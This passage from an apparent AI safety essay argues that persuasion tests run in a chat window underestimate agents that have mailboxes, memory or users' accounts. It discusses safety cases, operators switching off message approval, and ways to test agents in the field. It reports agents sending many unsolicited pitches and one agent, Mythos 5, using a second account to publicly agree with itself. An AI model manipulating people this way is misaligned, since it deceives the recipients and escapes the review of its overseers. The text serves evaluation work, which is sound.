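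A browser belongs in the first row even if the operator added it for research, because the agent can use it to send messages through contact forms. A combination of changes can matter more than any one of them. Memory is fairly harmless in an agent that can write only to its user, and so is a mailbox that holds every message for a careful reviewer. But an agent with its own address, a memory and no reviewer can correspond with someone for months, and a ten-minute chat with a paid participant doesn't show what would happen over that time.

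Some changes don't need a new study with thousands of people. If an operator adds an email tool that can reach only the company's own domain, and the harness enforces that restriction, the developer can reasonably rely on the old result for everyone outside the company. But even a small software change may need a new study. An operator who changes one setting from "approve each message" to "send freely" removes the only person who might have stopped a bad email.

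In its July test, AISI kept an old decision on internet access for too long while the models improved. An operator can make a similar mistake by giving an old model new access without reassessing it.

The party that changes a model's setting is often not the one that made the claim. The developer writes the safety case, but an operator connects the mailbox and a user switches off the approvals. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer justify its assumptions about the setting at the start, such as that customers will follow the terms of service, and that auditors revoke approval if those assumptions prove false. This could work if people can use the model only through the developer's servers, because the developer can then at least see which tools a customer has defined. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't see how the model is set up or withdraw it, so a claim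 is useful only if it holds in every realistic setting.

Clymer and colleagues also ask developers to assess each AI system separately and then examine how the systems interact. The iLands emails show why this second step matters, since a single polite pitch to Jeff Sebo would have passed a test for manipulation, and the problem was the number of pitches.

Researchers could test agents on real recipients without deceiving the public. For example, they could recruit roofing firms that agree to receive some test enquiries over three months, without knowing which ones, and pay them for their time. Some enquiries would come from people and others from agents with different permissions. The researchers could compare how often the firms replied and what prices they quoted. The firms would be somewhat more alert than usual, as Heiding's volunteers were, but much less alert than someone in a chat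 that begins with a consent form.

### Does access add reach but no skill?

Some people would object that most of this retesting is unnecessary, because access to a mailbox doesn't improve a model's arguments. On this view, a chat test makes persuasion easier by supplying the attention that an agent would have to earn. A model that can't persuade people who are paid to listen is unlikely to do better with people who are free to delete its message, so it is safe in those harder conditions. Access lets the model make more attempts, but it doesn't make people more attentive or trusting.

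There is good evidence for part of this, since the campaign texts, the Iranian comments and the iLands pitches described earlier mostly had no effect. People may also become warier of unsolicited mail as agents send more of it, which would lower the success rate. The table of repeated attempts would then overstate the danger. Google DeepMind gives a related reason for not recommending stricter security for models that reach its manipulation threshold. It expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against misuse on a large scale.

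The objection is strongest for mass mailings from unknown senders. It is weaker when access changes the conditions under which the model argues. An agent writing from its user's mailbox starts with the trust of the user's friends, which a chatbot in a test lacks. An agent with two accounts can use one to publicly agree with the other, as Mythos 5 did. These advantages raise the chance that each attempt succeeds, as well as the number of attempts, so access can substitute for skill.

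Scarce attention also protects some people much better than others. Voters lose nothing by ignoring a text from a stranger. But a roofer who ignores enquiries loses work, the maintainer of a popular program has to read what people submit, and a detective can't throw away a witness statement just because it came from somebody unknown. Reading messages from strangers is part of these people's jobs, so an agent doesn't have to be very persuasive to get their attention.

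An experiment could show how much of the effect is reach and how much is skill. The same model would make the same request of three comparable groups of people, one in a chat window, one from a new email address and one from the account of someone they know. If the success rate among those who read the message were the same in all three groups, the objection would be right, and developers could multiply their chat results by the expected number of readers. If the rate were much higher for the familiar account, chat results would be of little use for assessing an agent with access to such an account.
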